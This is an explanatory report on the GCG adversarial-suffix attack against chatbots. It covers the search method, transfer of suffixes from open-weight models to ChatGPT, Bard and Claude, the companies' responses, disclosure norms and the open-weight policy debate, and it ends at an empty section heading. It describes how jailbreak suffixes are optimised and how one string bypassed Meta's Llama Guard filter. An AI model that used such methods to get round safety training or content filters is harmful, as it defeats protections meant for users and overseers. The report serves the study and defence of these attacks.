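# Andy Zou and co-authors on disclosing the GCG attack and on open-weight models

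## The GCG attack and its dependence on open-weight models

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated method of searching for text that makes an AI chatbot comply with a request it would normally refuse. Andy Zou, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, published it on 27 July 2023 with Zifan Wang of the Center for AI Safety and two Carnegie Mellon professors, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. They had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the method earlier that week, Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times.

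The researchers computed the attack text on models that anyone can download. It also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose owners keep their inner workings private. Two disputes followed, and both depend on how GCG works. One is over whether the four researchers should have published a working attack, and the other is over whether companies that give their models away endanger those that don't.

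A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model. They train it first on huge amounts of internet text and then on examples of the conduct they want, including refusals. Kolter (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, compared the second stage to plastering over a wall, because the harmful knowledge stays in the model. A jailbreak is any input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. People had been writing jailbreaks by hand since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. One early trick, described in the Science News article *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, was to ask ChatGPT to play a chatbot without rules.

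An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, is one whose weights anyone can download. Many of the people discussed in this report call such models "open source". Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's website or programming interface.

The July version of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had four authors. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind joined them for the December 2023 revision. Earlier in 2023, Carlini, Nasr and others had reported that they could not reliably break aligned language models with the automatic search methods then available. Zou and colleagues cite that failure as the state of the field they set out to change with GCG.

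### How the search works

GCG appends a string of filler characters, called the adversarial suffix, to a request that an open-weight model refuses. It then changes the suffix one token at a time until the model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues targeted this opening rather than a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers. Requiring one wording would make the target too narrow, and a suffix tuned to one answer would be of little use for the next request. The opening turned out to be enough because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer.

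In one line, the search looks for the suffix *s* that achieves

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{m}\sum_{j}\,-\log p_m\left(y_j \mid x_j, s\right)$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is one of several harmful requests, *y<sub>j</sub>* is the agreeing opening that fits it, and *p<sub>m</sub>* is the probability that model *m* assigns to that opening, given the request and the suffix. The negative logarithm shrinks as the probability grows. The search is therefore after a single string that makes agreement likely for all of the requests, on all of the models, at once.

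Finding such a string is hard because text is made of whole tokens, so an attacker can't change a word slightly and check whether that helped, as they could with the color of a pixel. Trying every option is also impractical, because a Llama model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and even a ten-token suffix allows about 320,000 single-token replacements at each step.

GCG gets around this with the gradient, which measures how small changes to the input would change the output. The method treats tokens as if they could blend into one another and estimates, for each position in the suffix and each token in the vocabulary, how much a swap would raise the probability of agreement. Kolter warned against trusting these estimates, since a real swap is never small. GCG uses them only to make a shortlist of swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlist to get the true probabilities,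 keeps the best swap, and repeats the process.

Both halves of this loop require the model's weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a page on the website of their company Gray Swan, that with the weights they can compute exactly how probable an agreeing reply is compared with a refusal. Computing the gradient also requires working backwards through the weights. Someone using a closed chatbot sees only the reply, so they can tell from a refusal that the attempt failed, but not whether it came close or which change would bring it closer.

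Little of this method was new in 2023. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, uses the same kind of gradient but picks one position in advance and tries replacing only the token there, while GCG considers every position at each step. On Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot built from Meta's LLaMA, a single suffix from either method made the model comply with 98% of requests not used in the search. On Llama 2, the figures were 84% for GCG and 35% for AutoPrompt.

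### From open models to closed ones

Kolter was not very surprised that an attack succeeds when the attacker has all of a model's parameters. The surprise was that the attack also worked on ChatGPT, which the team discovered almost by accident. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the four had broken Meta's open model and were discussing the finding when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. Fredrikson said the team had not initially targeted closed chatbots.

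This is called transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model succeeds against another. The model used to build the attack is called the surrogate. GCG's search doesn't use the closed model at all; the attacker only pastes the finished string into it at the end. In the slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang wrote that "there is no Step 3" after listing the two steps of the procedure, which are attacking open models and copying the result into public chatbots.

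To measure transfer, Zou and colleagues built suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot from the LLaMA family, and tried them on five closed models with 388 new harmful requests. They counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to comply, whether or not its content was correct. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests that passed this test:

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
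|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| Several suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
| Success with any of these suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

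GPT-3.5 went from about seven requests out of 388 to about 336, and GPT-4 from 31 to 182. (The running text of the paper also gives 87.9% and 53.6% for these two models. The table is the better guide, since it breaks the results down by method.)

The bottom row favors the attacker because it allows at least four tries at each request, using three short suffixes and the long one that joins them, and counts the request as broken if any try works. The resulting rate can't be lower than that of the best single suffix, and it rises when the suffixes fail on different requests. On GPT-4, no single suffix worked on more than 34.5% of requests, but together they broke 46.9%. Their successes still overlapped considerably. If the three suffixes with figures in the table had succeeded independently, those three alone would have broken about 65% of the requests.

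The last row is the most relevant for an attacker who can retry at will. The rows above it better show how reliable a single pasted string is, and they agree with what Kolter told his audience in December 2023, before a live demonstration on GPT-3.5, that the attack works about half the time. Joining suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to make sense of the long string and asked what the user meant.

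The results for PaLM-2, the Google model behind Bard, are not directly comparable with the others. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply each time. They left PaLM-2 on its default settings, under which replies vary, collected eight replies to each prompt, and counted a success if any of the eight complied. If all requests were equally hard and the eight replies independent, a chance of just under 5% per reply would be enough to produce the 31.7% in the table. In the bottom row, where PaLM-2's success rate is 66.0%, each request had up to 32 chances to succeed, with four suffixes and eight replies to each. That result shows that the attack could work on PaLM-2, which complied with none of the requests when they were sent alone, but not that PaLM-2 was more vulnerable to the attack than GPT-4.

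The attack succeeded against Claude 2 on only 2.1% of requests, or about eight. Zou and colleagues correctly point out that the model never gave even these replies without the attack, but the paper's screenshot of Claude 2 complying took extra work by hand. The researchers first drew the chatbot into a word game that set up substitutes for key terms in the request, then applied the suffix. They also suspected that Claude's chat interface ran a content filter in front of the model. Manual effort also helped against GPT-3.5. One author reworded the requests on which the attack had failed, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

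These results are all from 2023, on models that are now retired. Google decommissioned its PaLM interface for developers on 15 August 2024, though its shutdown notice did not cover its Vertex AI cloud service. Anthropic retired Claude 2 on 21 July 2025, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Anthropic Claude 2 and Sonnet 3 models*. The percentages do not show how a current chatbot would respond to the same strings.

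### Why the strings transferred

The authors offered two explanations for why the attacks transfer but committed to neither. On the Gray Swan page, which lists Zou first, Zou and colleagues write that the attacks transfer "for reasons not fully understood".

One explanation is distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that the two come to behave alike. LMSYS wrote in *Vicuna* that it made the Vicuna model by fine-tuning a LLaMA model on conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users post their chats. The Decoder's *Vicuna* reports that there were 70,000 conversations, all with ChatGPT. Vicuna was therefore, in part, an imitation of ChatGPT with public weights, so an attack string that works on Vicuna might well work on ChatGPT too.

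The results for suffixes built on Vicuna alone fit this idea well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each complied with about a third of the requests, Claude 1 with 2.6% and Claude 2 with none. The results fit less well once the researchers added Guanaco to the search, as Claude 1's rate rose to 37.6% and GPT-4's fell to 29.1%. When the researchers tried all the suffixes, Claude 1 complied about as often as GPT-4, although Vicuna's makers had not trained it on Claude's outputs.

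In his December talk, Kolter said "we actually don't know" why the attack transfers, but he thought the other explanation most likely, that the models had learned the same things from much the same internet text. He dismissed similar architecture as the cause and said distillation might contribute but could not account for the attack's success on so many other models. He borrowed an idea from research on image classifiers, where models pick up patterns that look meaningless to people but help prediction. On this view, a garbled suffix may resemble something in the training data that makes compliance the likely continuation, and every model trained on similar data would have learned the same association.

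In an August 2023 talk quoted by Science News, Carlini had similarly suggested that the models are "kind of the same kinds of models" because they all train on large chunks of the internet. In the same article, Fredrikson spoke of correlations in odd parts of the training text that people are unaware of. These are conjectures by people who know the attack well, but none of them had examined the closed models' training data, which is not public.

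One measurement suggests that a suffix exploits both features that the surrogate models share with closed models and features that only the surrogates have. Zou and colleagues tracked a search on two surrogates, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested the suffix on closed models as the search progressed. The transfer rate rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the suffix fit the surrogates no worse. Late in the search, GCG seems to have been fitting the suffix to features that the closed models lacked.

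The two explanations can both be true, and at least the first is testable. To test it, the paper proposes distilling Claude or GPT-4 into an open model, building the attack on that model, and seeing whether the success rate improves. The revised version reports a result of this kind in a figure caption, without exact numbers. Suffixes built on LLaMA models that the researchers had fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes built on any other surrogate they compared.

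This is evidence that distillation can produce a better surrogate, but it is not a clean test of the original idea. If copying a model's outputs mainly exposes that one model, the gain should be concentrated on Claude, but the figure is an average over a set of closed models and cannot show whether it was. Training on Claude's outputs might equally have made a LLaMA model a better stand-in for chatbots in general.

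Either way, GCG still needs a model whose weights the attacker holds. The result suggests that this model need not resemble the target when its developer releases it, because the attacker may be able to make it more like the target afterwards by training it on the target's replies, which any customer can get. Kolter raised this possibility when an audience member asked whether a company could train its model to resist the known strings. He said an attacker could respond by distilling the hardened model into a new surrogate, though whether that would work was still to be seen.

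## Notifying the companies and publishing the code, July to December 2023

Metz reported that three of the companies behind the chatbots were notified earlier in the week the paper came out. It was published on a Thursday, so they had at most three days' warning, counting the week from Monday. Zou and colleagues list four companies in the introduction, writing that they "shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta, and Anthropic" before publishing, but they give no date.

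Both accounts can be true. In the paper's ethics statement and on the project website, Zou and colleagues mention only the companies that host the closed models they attacked. Meta hosted none of these because it releases its model weights, so a reporter who asked about the closed chatbots would not have heard about Meta. The "preliminary results" may also have gone out earlier than the notice Metz described. Kolter said in December only that the team had told the companies "a little bit beforehand", which doesn't settle the matter.

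At least two people at Google, Carlini and Nasr, knew about the attack earlier. The July paper, which they later joined as co-authors, thanks them for discussions during the project and for comments on several drafts. No record shows whether they warned the people who ran Bard.

### How this compares with software security

The usual practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maker about a flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Carlini described its origins in a podcast interview, *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025). Around 2000, one camp wanted to publish every flaw immediately, to warn others and pressure the maker. Another wanted to tell only the maker. The compromise was to give the maker notice with a fixed deadline, because a company without one often puts off the repair.

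Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix under its *90+30 policy*. If the maker meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90, or slightly later if a fix is about to arrive. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Willis (2021), presenting that year's version of the policy for Project Zero, gave its goals as faster fixes, more thorough fixes and quicker installation by users.

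Exceptions are rare. Project Zero (2019) lists 10 extensions in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in processor chips, where the makers got 216 days. (Carlini remembered it as a year.)

If the GCG authors had notified the companies on Monday 24 July and waited the full 90 days without a fix, they would have published on 22 October. By Metz's account, they gave the companies less time than Project Zero allows for a flaw that criminals are already using.

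The standard schedule allows an extra 30 days for users to install a fix, but that time has no use here. OpenAI can change ChatGPT on its own servers, and every user gets the change at once. Meta could release a more resistant Llama, but it could not alter the copies people had already downloaded, however long the wait.

Project Zero has since added a step that would have cleared up who knew what. Within a week of each report, the team now announces which company received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

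### What the authors released and what they held back

Along with the paper, Zou and his co-authors released their code and AdvBench, the test set they had built for the study. AdvBench has 500 harmful statements for a model to repeat word for word and 500 harmful requests for it to carry out. The team generated them with an uncensored variant of Vicuna, using examples they had written themselves. *LLM Attacks*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, describes the public code repository, whose MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. A project website showed prerecorded replies from GPT-3.5 with and without the attack suffix.

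Metz reported that Zou and his co-authors revealed some suffixes and withheld others to prevent widespread misuse. They also cut detailed dangerous instructions from the chatbots' replies in the body of the paper, and picked examples for the website that they judged too vague or indirect to do much harm.

The paper contradicts itself on whether it withholds full prompts. In the discussion, Zou and colleagues write that they avoid quoting full prompts "to mitigate harm", and they print only fragments there. Discover's *Adversarial attack makes ChatGPT produce objectionable content* accordingly reported that the authors had not published the prompts. But the appendix to the July version contains complete prompts for ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, including the suffixes, with the full replies. Metz's article also printed a suffix, as did Will Knight's in WIRED the following week. This probably did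 little harm. The appendix uses a single request so grandiose that the replies are of no practical use, and Knight called the researchers' examples "fairly generic".

The code matters more than any of these strings. Kolter told Metz that the method could quickly produce any number of new attacks. Once the code was public, anyone with the skill and hardware to run it could make them. Keeping some suffixes secret could therefore stop only people who would paste a string into a chatbot but would not generate one themselves.

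In the 2025 interview, Carlini said the field needs to reach a point where "a random person off the street" can't easily break a model with "off-the-shelf GitHub code". The GCG repository is code of this kind, but Carlini was calling for sturdier systems and did not suggest that researchers keep such code private.

### The reasons for publishing

Zou and his co-authors acknowledge in their ethics statement that the work could help people get harmful content out of public chatbots. They still thought it important to disclose the research "in full", and they give several reasons.

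One reason is that the techniques are simple and had appeared in similar forms before. Kolter later called GCG "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradient information. The paper's experiments partly support this. Zou and his co-authors ran the older AutoPrompt search with the rest of their own method, including its target, a reply that opens by agreeing to the request. With a new suffix for each request, AutoPrompt got Vicuna to comply with 95% of requests and Llama 2 with 45%, compared with 99% and 56% for GCG. Someone who had combined the published pieces in 2022 or early 2023 might well have had a working attack.

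GCG's advantage was much larger on harder tasks. When the aim was to make the model produce one exact harmful statement, GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. So GCG's ideas had precedents, but no previously published method was as reliable. Its simplicity also complicates the case made by Zou and his co-authors, because a method that is easy to implement is easy to misuse once someone has described it. But that simplicity also suggests that releasing the code added less risk than it would have for a difficult method.

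Zou and co-authors also write that the techniques "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team" set on producing harmful content. Their own account of the field gives some reason to doubt this, since Carlini, Nasr and others had tried automated attacks on aligned models shortly before and failed. To explain why such attacks did not yet exist, Zou and co-authors suspect that earlier researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where a string of gibberish proves little. They also suspect that only recent models made it worthwhile to try to extract forbidden answers.

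That explains a general lack of interest, but not why a group that was specifically trying failed. Carlini's slides for a 2023 talk, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, describe how that group then tested whether its attacks had failed because they were weak or because the models' safety training had worked. It built test cases that it could solve by brute force, and the existing attacks did poorly on those too, so the attacks were at fault. By June 2023, experts had reason to think that a better search would succeed, and GCG appeared a month later.

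This makes it likely that another skilled academic group would have found something similar before long. It is weaker evidence about criminals, who may have lacked the expertise or any reason to bother while handwritten jailbreaks still worked. The word "ultimately" does not specify how long discovery would have taken. If rediscovery was likely within a year, keeping the method secret forever would have achieved little, but the authors could still have given the companies 90 days.

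Their next reason is that handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the added harm was small "for the time being". According to Fast Company's *Computer scientists claim to have discovered ‘unlimited’ ways to jailbreak ChatGPT*, the magazine's staff jailbroke ChatGPT in February 2023 with rules posted on Reddit, and new versions of the trick were still going around that summer.

The authors can't rely too heavily on the existence of earlier jailbreaks to defend releasing GCG, because the more it improves on them, the more harm its release could add. They present GCG as a serious advance, writing on the project website that companies can often patch handwritten jailbreaks easily, whereas their method yields a virtually unlimited supply.

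A stronger reason for the claim is that chatbots in 2023 could give little dangerous help. Fredrikson said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement that the direct harms "may not be especially severe" at the moment. Kolter made the same point in December about his demonstration, in which ChatGPT explained how to hotwire a car. He said that the instructions probably didn't work and that he could find much worse on the internet.

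The authors recognize that this argument will not hold indefinitely. They expected the risks to grow once language models began to act on their own, and Fredrikson told WIRED that an attack might push a bot that can book flights or contact people into doing something harmful. The published code would still be available when models had become more capable.

In December, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that other systems can use to judge whether a text is safe. Kolter's team ran GCG on it the same day and found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe. Kolter credited Meta with not claiming that the tool could resist such attacks, but he thought it odd to have a content filter that anyone could switch off by pasting in some text.

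The last reason in the ethics statement is that publicity would "clarify the dangers" of automated attacks and the trade-offs in using language models. Some experts drew similar lessons at the time. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computing professor at MIT, told WIRED that no important decision should rest with a language model alone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, hoped the work would shift effort from aligning models to protecting the systems that people might attack with them, such as social networks. However, people could have drawn these lessons from a paper and a demonstration, so the lessons do little to justify releasing the code.

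Fredrikson's argument better supports publishing the code. In the Carnegie Mellon University announcement, he said that building a strong defense often starts with learning how to carry out the attack. Developers need a working attack to test a defense. They also need one for adversarial training, a defense the paper discusses, in which they run the attack repeatedly during training and teach the model to refuse each time. Zou and colleagues later credited the paper, on the Gray Swan page, with setting off a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaking and defense.

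The history of image classifiers gives less reason for optimism. Kolter had worked on the same problem in image classifiers for years, and in December he told his audience that the field had made little or no progress in a decade. Defenses existed, but hardly anyone used them because they made the classifiers much worse at ordinary classification. Publishing attacks may well be necessary for building defenses, but in that field it had not been enough to produce practical ones.

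### What the companies did with the notice

The companies responded well in public. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, told Metz that the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. OpenAI told Fast Company that it was "grateful" for the feedback but did not answer when the magazine asked whether it had already known of the weakness. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that there was "more work to be done" and that the company was trying out stronger guardrails in the model itself and additional layers of defense. Google's spokesman, Elijah Lawal, called the attack "an issue across LLMs" and said that Bard already had important guardrails, which Google would keep improving. None of the companies complained about the timing or the code in these statements.

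Knight reported that in the first days each company had blocked the exploits described in the paper but had found no way to block such attacks in general. Kolter sent Knight new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, adding, "We have thousands of these."

In December, Kolter said that releasing the paper, code, data and some attacks had been "the right strategy". He thought the companies had blocked only the exact string printed in the press, using a regex, a filter that looks for a particular pattern of text. He guessed that they had done this only because so many people were trying that string. He didn't blame them, since he thought a misbehaving chatbot did little harm.

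Other parts of the same talk suggest that at least two companies had done more than filter a string. Kolter said that about two months earlier, around October, the team's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT. The chatbot would begin an answer, then break off and decline. He supposed that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use, though he said he could not confirm this. He also thought that Anthropic had changed something in Claude 2 and then applied the same change to Claude 1. Claude 1 had become much more resistant than when the team tested it, though they could still break it with some manual work. Kolter inferred the companies' changes as an outsider and may have been wrong.

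### Whether longer notice would have helped

The usual case for a waiting period depends on the maker being able to fix the flaw in that time. Kolter told WIRED that the attack was something like a buffer overflow, a software bug in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by correcting the code, but Kolter said in the same article that he knew of no way to patch the weakness that GCG exploited.

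Carlini makes the same distinction. When he and colleagues found a way to steal part of OpenAI's model through its programming interface, they told OpenAI first, because OpenAI could change the interface to stop the attack. He sees less point in a waiting period for adversarial examples, the broader family of attacks that includes GCG. Researchers had been trying to solve that problem for ten years, he said in 2025, and "another 90 days is not going to help you at all". He might still tell the company as a courtesy, so that it could add a few filters against that particular attack. His thinking at the time of the release is harder to establish. One slide from his 2023 talk is headed "A brief comment on responsible disclosure" but has no text under the heading.

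On this view, a few days' notice was nearly as good as three months. A filter for known strings takes little time to write, and it protects against people who copy a string from a newspaper. But if Kolter was right about the moderation model, OpenAI had tried a broader defense by around October, within the 90 days that Project Zero would have allowed. With that much notice, the company might have had some protection in place when the code came out, at least for a while. It might equally have found, before publication instead of after, that the protection had too many drawbacks in everyday use.

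Carlini was also unsure whether software was the right comparison. Biologists had raised with him the case of someone who works out how to create a new pathogen. A waiting period would not help there either, but few people would see that as a reason to publish immediately. He leaned toward the software model, partly because he had started out in that field, and he expected AI researchers to settle on norms within a year or two.

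In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that many developers still offered no official way to report a jailbreak. They argue that notifying companies is useful because companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google disagrees, saying that such fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, a researcher who finds an attack like GCG today should wait before publishing it. That doesn't show that companies could have used the time in 2023, when Kolter knew of no general fix.

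Published criticism of the GCG release is hard to find. Metz and WIRED quoted four outside experts, and none objected to it. One of them, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who also worked at Google, called the paper "a game changer". Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closest to an objection with their general rule that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak openly before the companies have patched it, because others could use it in the meantime. The GCG release broke that rule, since new suffixes still worked on ChatGPT and Bard after publication. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose the rule in response to models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, and they do not apply it to the chatbots of 2023.

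They are just as critical of too much secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programs for jailbreaks that could help with such weapons, and participants must sign agreements not to publish their findings without permission. Anthropic's terms cover even flaws it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Zou and his co-authors were under no such agreement, so they could warn all the companies before publishing.

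## The dispute over open-weight models after the paper

When the GCG paper came out, Meta was already being criticized for giving its models away. It had offered the first LLaMA in early 2023 only to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial license, but the weights quickly leaked. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and add that two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to express concern. In July 2023, Meta let anyone download Llama 2.

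Metz reported that some in the industry criticized the decision because they feared that powerful AI would spread "with little regard for controls". Meta said that open release would speed up progress and help people understand the risks. Other supporters of open release argued that tight control by a few companies stifled competition. Metz expected the GCG paper to make this dispute "even more contentious", since the researchers had used open models to break closed ones.

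### How one company's release could weaken another's safeguards

GCG gave critics of open weights an argument about harm to other companies' models, whereas most objections concern what people might do with the open model itself. The search needs access to a model's weights, but the attacks it finds can transfer to other models, so a company that keeps its own weights private is still exposed to attacks developed on open ones. Fredrikson said that people could use this method to attack even a "big trillion parameter closed-source model".

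The Center for AI Safety, where Wang worked, made this argument the following week in *AI Safety Newsletter #17*. It warned that "one open source model can jeopardize the security of many other AI systems" and called GCG another risk that Meta's open model, Llama 2, had enabled.

The experiments don't support blaming Llama 2. The suffixes in the transfer tests came from Vicuna and Guanaco, both built on the first LLaMA, so the attack on ChatGPT would have worked even if Meta had never released Llama 2. Meta had tried to limit access to the first LLaMA, but the limits failed within weeks. The newsletter called for more research on defenses and advised governments, companies and individuals to trust AI systems less. It did not propose the restrictions on releasing weights that would follow from the argument against open weights.

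### The authors' reply and Kahn's dissent

Kolter and Fredrikson rejected the argument the day after the paper came out. For the Fortune article *Researchers find a way to easily bypass guardrails on OpenAI's ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) asked them whether their work meant that companies should not release powerful models openly. They told him that it absolutely did not, and that they would never have found the weakness without open models to experiment on. Fredrikson added that he would rather have many people working on better defenses than have "people sitting around with zero day exploits", meaning attacks that a system's maker doesn't yet know about.

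Kolter argued that forcing every company to keep its models closed would not help. Governments and well-financed criminals would still have the money to build their own models and develop such attacks, but independent academics could no longer work out how to defend against them.

Training costs suggest he was right about who could afford it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Vicuna-7B, one of the models the GCG team attacked, has a tenth as many parameters, so a model of that size would cost much less. A government or a large criminal group could easily pay for one, but most academics could not spend that much on a single experiment.

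Kolter's argument omits the AI companies, which hold the weights of their own models and could run a search like GCG on them directly. Keeping all weights closed would have shut out independent researchers, but not the companies, which also had a reason to find and fix the flaw. Still, the companies had that opportunity before July 2023, and it was a university team working on open models that published the attack.

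The discovery argument and the case against open weights also share the premise that public weights make attacks like GCG easier to find. The two sides disagree about what happens after someone finds one. Having more researchers look for attacks helps if they can turn their discoveries into defenses, but otherwise the discoveries may help attackers more.

Kolter partly supported his opponents on this point when he told Kahn that the poor record of defenses for image classifiers might not bode well for language models. But a discovery can be useful even without a fix. In his December talk, Kolter said that people should be "widely aware" of these vulnerabilities and use language models only where they have adequate protections or where a failure would do little harm. A company that has read about GCG can decide not to let a chatbot handle its payments, which it couldn't do if only an intelligence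 agency knew of the attack.

Kahn was not persuaded and called the findings "a serious blow to open-source A.I.", for reasons that had little to do with transfer. He saw signs that the US government was leaning toward making companies keep their weights private, and he doubted that businesses would build products on open models with "proven and easily exploited security vulnerabilities". Unlike the Center for AI Safety, which worried about people who rely on closed models, Kahn worried about those who rely on open ones.

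The GCG results partly support Kahn. A single string broke Llama 2 far more often than GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 did almost as badly as Llama 2, so a business that chose GPT-3.5 for its security would have gained very little. Later testing also gives Kahn some support. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, though his team could still break every frontier model it tested.

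### The same result as a risk and as a benefit

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, foresaw early on that people would cite GCG as an argument against open models. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, he called this "a terrible argument", comparable to those made against open-source software. He thought studying open systems was, for now, essential to learning how to harden closed ones.

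In the same post, Schneier doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against this kind of attack. The two views are consistent, since partial protection is worth having. But his doubt weakens the comparison with software, where finding a bug usually leads to a patch that removes it.

Seger and colleagues, most of them researchers in AI governance, examined this comparison in detail. They cite GCG as one way open weights help people misuse AI, and conclude from it that releasing one model can expose the weaknesses of others. GCG is a small part of their case. They give at least as much weight to how easily people can remove an open model's safety filters, which in the image generator Stable Diffusion means deleting one line of code, and to the possibility of training an open model to be more dangerous.

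To judge whether openness helps attackers or defenders more, they use a set of questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

- Would attackers or defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- How well can each side understand and apply it?
- How many more people will help to find solutions?
- Are effective solutions available?
- How hard is it to get those solutions to everyone who needs them?

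Disclosing a bug in ordinary software tends to favor defenders, because attackers would probably have found it themselves, and a patch usually fixes it completely and is easy to distribute. Seger and colleagues expect the balance to shift toward attackers as AI models become more capable, because safety research is slow and expensive and fixes are often neither simple nor easy to apply.

The case for disclosing GCG is mixed. According to Kolter, well-funded attackers could have developed it without open models, and the paper did bring many more researchers to the problem. But no general fix was available. If someone found one, companies could easily apply it to their closed models, which are the models the transfer argument concerns.

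Seger and colleagues judged that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. But they expected some highly capable models in the near future that they thought developers should not release openly, "at least not initially". Instead, they proposed giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access to such models.

This proposal partly answers Kolter and Fredrikson. A university team could in principle compute gradients on a closed model under an agreement with its owner. But the owner would choose the team and might want a say in what the team published. Zou and his co-authors needed no one's permission to attack Vicuna or to publish the results.

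Kapoor and colleagues instead cite the GCG paper as evidence that open weights help science, listing it among examples of research that used open models. They are 25 authors, including researchers at Princeton and Stanford and one at Meta, and they thank Kolter and Carlini for extensive feedback. The last author is Arvind Narayanan, one of the outside experts who commented on GCG in 2023.

Kapoor and colleagues' main contribution is a method for assessing marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. An assessment should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, show what open models add, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state its assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven earlier studies, including the one by Seger and colleagues,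 and found the analysis incomplete in six. They note that an incomplete analysis may still be correct but doesn't show that open models have increased the risk.

By this standard, the marginal risk from transfer in 2023 was probably small. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, and anyone who wanted harmful text could get it from an open model with its safeguards removed.

Transfer also complicates the method itself. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and suggest comparing open release with how well a closed model's defenses actually work. But if open weights help people break closed models, earlier open releases have already weakened those defenses, and the comparison would make a new open model's marginal risk look smaller than the total effect of open release. The seven kinds of misuse the paper surveys, from spear phishing to biological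 weapons, don't include damage to another company's safeguards.

### What restricting new releases could achieve

Someone who accepts the transfer argument still has to explain what a restriction would accomplish now. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can stop distributing a model but can't recall existing copies, which people can keep sharing. Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2 will remain available to anyone who wants to use them to develop an attack.

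Old open models might become less useful surrogates as closed models change, but they could remain fair stand-ins for some time if suffixes transfer because models learn from much the same internet text. Attackers might also be able to update an old model through distillation, by training it on a closed model's replies, as the GCG paper's results with Claude's outputs suggest. A ban on new open releases would not prevent this, though a closed model's owner could try to detect customers who collect replies in bulk.

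Restricting open-weight models would protect closed models more if stronger open models made better surrogates. Schneier raised this as an open question in 2023. He thought it "fairly likely" that a more powerful open system would yield more reliable or more general jailbreaks, but he had no data. If he was right, each new release would increase the danger to closed models, and holding back the best ones would slow attackers down. Otherwise, the leak of the first LLaMA had already given attackers most of what they needed for transfer attacks.

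GCG is a fairly weak reason to restrict new open-weight releases compared with the risk of direct misuse. Withholding a model that could help someone build a biological weapon prevents people from using it for that purpose, whether or not attacks developed on open models transfer to closed ones.

### Zou's and Carlini's positions

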